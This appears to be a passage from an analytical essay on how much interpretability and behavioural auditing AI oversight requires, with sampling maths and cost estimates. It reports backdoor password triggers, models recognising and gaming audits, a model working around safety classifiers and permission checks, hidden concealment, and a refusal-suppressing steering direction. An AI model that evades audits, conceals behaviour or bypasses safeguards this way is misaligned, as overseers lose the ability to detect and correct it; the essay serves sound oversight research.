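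The published rates also depend on the investigator. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, and much stronger models are now available, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which Slocum and colleagues used to judge their trials. A stronger agent would probably use its tools better and think of better hypotheses, so the 35.5% is likely too low for a current agent on the same 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect the advantage of scaffolded tools to shrink as agents improve. Detection rates on newer targets may not rise as much, because those models have also become more capable. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model able to recognise an audit could behave well until it is over, and none of their saboteurs was trained to do this.

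## How much investigation does oversight need?

Overseers make several kinds of claim about a model, and an investigation that is more than enough for one kind can be far too small for another. "Most of this model's features are interpretable" is about an average. "This feature detects harmful requests" is about one component, and "it does nothing else" is about how that component responds to every possible input. "This model does not sabotage its users' work" is about the model's behavior and doesn't mention components.

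### "This model's components are interpretable on average"

An estimate of an average can be wrong because the sampled components are unusual or because the measurements of each one are noisy. If an investigator samples n components at random and collects t independent judgments of each, the typical error is

error = √( σ_c²/n + σ_j²/(n·t) )

where σ_c measures how much the components really differ and σ_j how much judgments of the same component vary. With a fixed number of judgments, n·t is constant, so only the first term depends on how the investigator divides them, and it shrinks as n grows. The table shows three ways to spend 800 judgments if σ_c is 0.1 and σ_j is 0.3.

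| Design | Error in the model's average | Error in one component's score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 components, 100 judgments each | 0.037 | 0.03 |
| 80 components, 10 judgments each | 0.015 | 0.09 |
| 800 components, 1 judgment each | 0.011 | 0.30 |

Judging 800 components once each is the best design for estimating the average but the worst for assessing any single component. The errors largely cancel out in the average, but each component's verdict keeps the full error of its one judgment, which here is three times as large as the real differences between components.

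Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) faced this choice in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, which compared how well people understand the features of six vision models. In a pilot, they collected judgments on 80 neurons from DINOv2 and found an average score of 0.5555. They then simulated smaller studies by resampling the data. The average typically varied by 0.014 with 30 neurons and by 0.006 with 60. With all 80 neurons but only one image and three trials for each, it varied by 0.028. They concluded that covering more neurons approached the full pilot's average faster than measuring each one more carefully, and their main study covered between 545 and 1,305 features per model.

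The conclusion is sound, but the formula supports it better than the pilot does. The simulated studies did not all use the same number of judgments, and those with fewer judgments per neuron still covered all 80 neurons. The reference score was also the average of those same 80 neurons, so a sample of 60 was bound to come close to it. The published figures fit sampling without replacement. They imply an error of about 0.013 for a sample of 60 from a model with thousands of neurons, roughly twice the pilot's figure.

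Testing more neurons makes a biased test's results more precise but does not correct the bias. In an older test, people saw images that activated a neuron strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones that gave almost no information about the neuron. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, apparently by ruling out whatever the weakly activating images showed. The first model had originally scored higher (83% against 80%), but the second was further above its own baseline, so the original ranking was wrong.

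Even when the average is good, there may also be a small group of components that nobody can interpret, and those may be the ones an overseer most needs to understand.

### "This component does X"

Part of this claim takes fairly little work to test. If 90 of 100 randomly chosen firings fit the label, the true share is probably between 83% and 94%. Testing sensitivity requires a separate sample of inputs that contain X, and testing a claim about effects requires interventions.

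Checking costs more when the concept is rare and people have to do the work. In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues wanted the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of a concept across 50,000 images. Each rating cost $0.004, so having three people rate every image would have cost $600 per label, and the team had 1,000 labels to test. They spent $720, and estimate that a conventional study of the same accuracy, using a random sample of images, would have cost $108,000.

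Most of the saving came from *importance sampling*, which cut the number of ratings by a factor of about 30. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 90 images will contain no example of it 91% of the time. The team used an image-text model, SigLIP, to guess which images showed the concept, then sampled more heavily from images that the guess and the neuron's activation suggested would matter most to the correlation. To keep the estimate fair, they gave these images proportionally less weight, so an image 50 times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample counted one-fiftieth as much.

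The rest came from a better way to combine ratings. Raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. Among 1,000 images of which ten show the concept, a rater would correctly mark about nine and wrongly mark about 129. The team used Bayes' rule, which for independent errors gives

odds after rating = odds before rating × (0.87/0.13)^(yes votes − no votes)

Two "yes" votes raise the probability that a concept is present from 1% to only 31%, but they raise it to 98% if SigLIP's initial estimate was 50%. Starting from SigLIP's estimates reduced the number of ratings by another factor of about five.

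The final design used 90 images and two raters per image, at a cost of $0.72 per label. The team expected the estimated correlation to be off by about 12% of its true value, or 16% without SigLIP's guesses in the combining step. These figures come from a trial on five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", so the error for vaguer labels may be larger. The method is also efficient only because the investigator already knows which concept to look for, so it doesn't speed up the search for a use that nobody has thought of.

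### "This component does nothing else"

Suppose a component has another use that accounts for a share q of its firings. As with repeated audit runs, n independent random firings all miss that use with probability (1 − q)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the investigator needs

(1 − q)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, log(0.05) is about −3, and log(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small, so the number of examples is about 3/q.

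| Share of firings (q) | Random firings needed | Text needed if the component fires on one token in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 300,000 tokens |
| 1% | 300 | 3 million tokens |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30 million tokens |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 300 million tokens |

The examples have to be a random sample of all firings, which the usual 20 top-activating examples are not. Even random samples are usually small. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test accepted features that fired as few as 15 times in two million tokens. Reading all 15 examples would give a 95% chance of noticing another use only if that use made up at least 18% of the feature's firings.

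The rule also assumes that the reader recognises the other use every time it appears. A reader who notices it only half the time needs twice as many examples. And 95% confidence for each component still allows many mistakes across a model. If 1,000 components each had another use that made up 1% of firings, a reader who checked 300 examples of each would miss that use in about 50 components.

Reading 3,000 examples would cost $12 per component at the crowd workers' rate. If each example has 40 tokens, a language model could read them for about two cents at the price Marin-Llobet and Ferrando give for GPT-4o mini, $0.15 per million input tokens. Testing many components at this depth is therefore affordable, provided the language model reads the examples reliably.

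However many examples the investigator reads, they support a weaker claim than the label suggests, which is that any other use probably makes up less than a share q of firings in similar text. If an input never occurs in the text, its q is zero, and no sample of that text will show how the component responds to it. A component studied only on English prose could do something different on code, or on text about events that happened after the sampled text was collected.

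Adversaries make this worse because they choose inputs instead of drawing them at random. Suppose someone has secretly trained a model to ignore its safety rules whenever a prompt contains a certain password. The password appears nowhere in ordinary text, so checking 3 million random examples is no more likely to reveal the component that detects it than checking 3,000. But anyone who knows the password can activate that component every time.

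Searching for inputs that activate the component unexpectedly can help, but failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist. A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, but the proofs by Gross and colleagues are about average accuracy. They guarantee that a network with 16.8 million possible inputs is at least 95.3% accurate, so it could still fail on nearly 800,000 of them, and an adversary would need only one. Protecting against adversaries requires a proof that holds for every input in the relevant set.

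### "This model has no hidden behaviour of this kind"

The same rule applies to an audit's trials. If 3,000 independent trials show no sabotage, the auditor can be 95% confident that it occurs in less than about 0.1% of such trials, assuming that the judge would have recognised it. But an overseer usually wants to know how likely it is that the model has the behaviour at all. If π is the probability before the audit, d is the share of models with the behaviour that the audit would catch, and harmless models always pass, then after a clean result

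probability = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

Suppose π is 10%. If an audit that catches 58% of such models, the rate for AuditBench's best tool, finds nothing, the probability falls to 4.5%. Lowering it to 1% would require an audit that catches 91%. An overseer can therefore choose an acceptable risk and calculate how good the audit has to be. The weak point in this calculation is the catch rate, d, because auditors can measure it only on planted behaviours, which may be easier to find than the one they are worried about.

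Extra trials do little to raise d when the model can tell it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, discusses an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Repeating the original tests would probably have kept giving a rate near zero. The 8% is not necessarily the model's natural rate, because the intervention could have caused some of the misbehaviour. The Google DeepMind team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this work.

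Rare behaviours may also appear only after release, when a model handles far more requests than any audit covers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. If a behaviour had a 0.01% chance of appearing in each transcript, an audit of 2,100 transcripts would miss it 81% of the time, and auditors would need about 30,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An audit that tries to provoke the behaviour could need far fewer.

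### Labelling a whole model

The table multiplies published costs per feature by ten million, a realistic number of features for a large model. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million.

| Work on each feature | Cost per feature | Cost for ten million |
|---|---|---|
| One label from GPT-4o mini | $0.0002 | $2,000 |
| Four rounds of revision by GPT-4o mini | $0.006 | $60,000 |
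| Four rounds of revision by GPT-5.4 (estimate) | $0.125 | $1.25 million |
| Crowd workers' ratings of one label | $0.72 | $7.2 million |

The first three rows use figures from Marin-Llobet and Ferrando for InterpAgent and the one-shot labels they compared it with. Their estimate for GPT-4o mini was about three times too low, and the $1.25 million could be too low by a similar factor. The last row uses the cost of the crowdsourcing study, which tested neurons in vision models. InterpAgent also took about three minutes per feature, so ten million features would take 56 years one at a time, or 20 days with 1,000 copies in parallel.

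A developer of frontier models could afford any of these. But even $1.25 million would only buy ten million better-tested labels describing when features fire. The agent tests each label on 24 prompts that it writes itself, so the labels would not rule out the features doing other things.

Investigating every feature equally thoroughly is wasteful because few decisions depend on any one label. In a staged plan, investigators give every feature a quick label and run the demanding tests only on features that someone intends to rely on, for instance in a monitor. The feature counts below are illustrative.

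| Stage | Features | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 10,000,000 | One cheap label | $2,000 |
| Possibly relevant to safety | 100,000 | Revised label from a stronger model | $12,500 |
| A decision depends on the label | 1,000 | Two people read 3,000 random firings of each | $24,000 |
| An error would be serious | 10 | Interventions and searches for unusual inputs, ten researcher-days each | 100 researcher-days |

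Excluding the researchers' time, this costs $38,500, which is less than revising every label with the cheapest model. The third stage should also test sensitivity, and it should test effects if the decision depends on them.

The plan's main weakness is its first step. If the quick labels lead the investigator to discard 30% of the features that matter, later work won't recover them. This could easily happen. For example, one feature that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied pushed a model towards the concept of war, but looked like a business feature from its top-activating examples.

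Checking a random sample of discarded features helps, but the sample has to be large. If 300 sampled features all turn out to be irrelevant, the investigator can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the discarded features matter, but 1% of 9.9 million is still 99,000 features. Checking 30,000 and finding none that matter would lower the limit to about 990 features, and would cost $3,750 at $0.125 each.

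Another safeguard is to select some features by what the model does instead of by their labels. A second part of InterpAgent takes groups of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and looks for features that fire more on one group. A language model then screens the candidates. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando kept four features for harmful content across three layers of Gemma-2-2B. In a separate demonstration, they used the agent to find a direction connected with requests about explosives, then suppressed it in the version of the model trained to follow instructions. The model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request, but it still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless ones normally. The demonstration used only a few prompts, so the direction needs more study before anyone can reach a verdict about what it does.

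### How much rigour is enough?

Leavitt and Morcos argue that an interpretation should make predictions that could prove false. Their best evidence is the history of saliency maps, heatmaps that are supposed to show which parts of an image led to a network's decision. The maps looked convincing, and researchers applied them to medical images. Researchers later found that many of the methods produced nearly the same map after they replaced the network's weights with random numbers. The maps often resembled the output of a program that traces edges, and people tend to find edges meaningful whatever the network is doing.

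People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have understood a model. In the study by Colin and colleagues, participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features. But they did worse on DINOv2 than on the other five models when they had to point to where a feature would fire in a new image, and their descriptions of its features agreed with each other the least.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to make a vague claim falsifiable. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how a network works predicts nothing definite. A better version predicts that ablating neurons that respond to curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that ablating more selective neurons will reduce it more. It also includes a competing hypothesis, that the network relies more on patterns spread across many neurons, in which case removing a "curve" direction should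 reduce that accuracy more than ablating single neurons. Stating such predictions takes almost no effort, and researchers would often have run the experiment anyway, so it is reasonable to expect them to state predictions even for modest claims.

Proof is far more demanding. A proof has to account for the unexplained parts of a network, which an average over test prompts can hide. *Evaluating Explanations* adds that a useful guarantee generally requires explaining the causes inside the network, so a label that only correlates with a component's activity is not enough. But the guarantees so far cover only toy models, single layers or very small changes to an input. If a regulator required proof for claims about a whole frontier model, developers could not currently make those claims. That may be right for a claim like "this component can never do anything else", but requiring proof for weaker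 claims would discard a lot of useful evidence.

The team at Google DeepMind accepts partial understanding if it helps with a practical task. It gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks, partly because of its own experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, the team judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active features, but found it hard to tell how much an improvement on that measure mattered. The team learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

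The Sonnet 4.5 case is the team's main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), which argues for tasks that researchers can check on today's models and that connect to concrete safety goals. Anthropic's researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and the best direction for suppressing its recognition of tests came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, not from an autoencoder. The team recommends trying simple methods first and limiting open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that could validate the results.

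A practical task can also mislead. The post gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test made of such cases and fail against a model that lies carefully. Judging research by short-term usefulness may also steer researchers away from important discoveries. One reader raises this objection in the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of *a pragmatic vision for interpretability*, arguing that nobody could have predicted the practical value of Newton's or Darwin's work. That is a good argument for funding some basic research, but it does not help an overseer who has to decide about a particular model this month.

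The two positions overlap, because Google DeepMind counts testing a falsifiable prediction as a practical task, and Leavitt and Morcos ask for such tests. They disagree about how complete an explanation has to be before anyone relies on it. The required completeness depends on the use. If a steering direction makes tests more informative, an overseer can benefit from it without knowing everything else it does. Relying on a monitor as the only barrier to a dangerous action requires much stronger evidence, because the cases it misses matter as much as the ones it catches.

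A third option is to start with behavioural testing. Decisions about release depend mostly on what a model will do, and behavioural tests measure that directly, without any theory of the model's components. They are also relatively cheap. In AuditBench, the most successful tools were black-box tools that generated many varied prompts, and at Anthropic a person caught the overt saboteurs by reading the worst transcripts. Most of the early budget should therefore go to behavioural tests. Looking inside the model becomes more worthwhile when it may recognise the test, when the trigger may be too rare to find by sampling, or when auditors need to know why a behaviour occurred to tell whether a fix will last.

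### What developers disclose about their audits

System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, describe methods in more detail than effort. Anthropic's September 2026 card lists an automated behavioural audit, monitoring of internal use, a review of training data, and analysis of the model's internals. It also has a section on possible blind spots in the automated audit, and separate tests of whether the model can evade safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and outside testers included METR, which evaluates AI models. The card's summary and introduction do not give the number of staff or hours involved.

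*Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before making the model available in agentic tools inside the company. Anthropic described this earlier model as its most capable at that point. The team came from several groups, including alignment and interpretability. The summary also reports that white-box methods regularly found internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment while the model was misbehaving, even when its written reasoning showed none. This is a good reason to include such methods, although a feature labelled "concealment" should be tested like any other before its activation counts as evidence of concealment.

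Twenty-four hours is hard to interpret without knowing how many people and agents were working. In that time, one copy of InterpAgent could revise about 490 feature labels, and 1,000 copies could revise about 490,000. Outside reviewers have begun to examine this kind of reporting. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they are.

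The number of trials and the audit's detection rate would be more informative than the hours spent. Anthropic's figure of fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs is useful because it shows how often its monitor found a particular problem. To judge how common the problem is, a reader would also need to know how many outputs Anthropic monitored and what share of cases the monitor catches.
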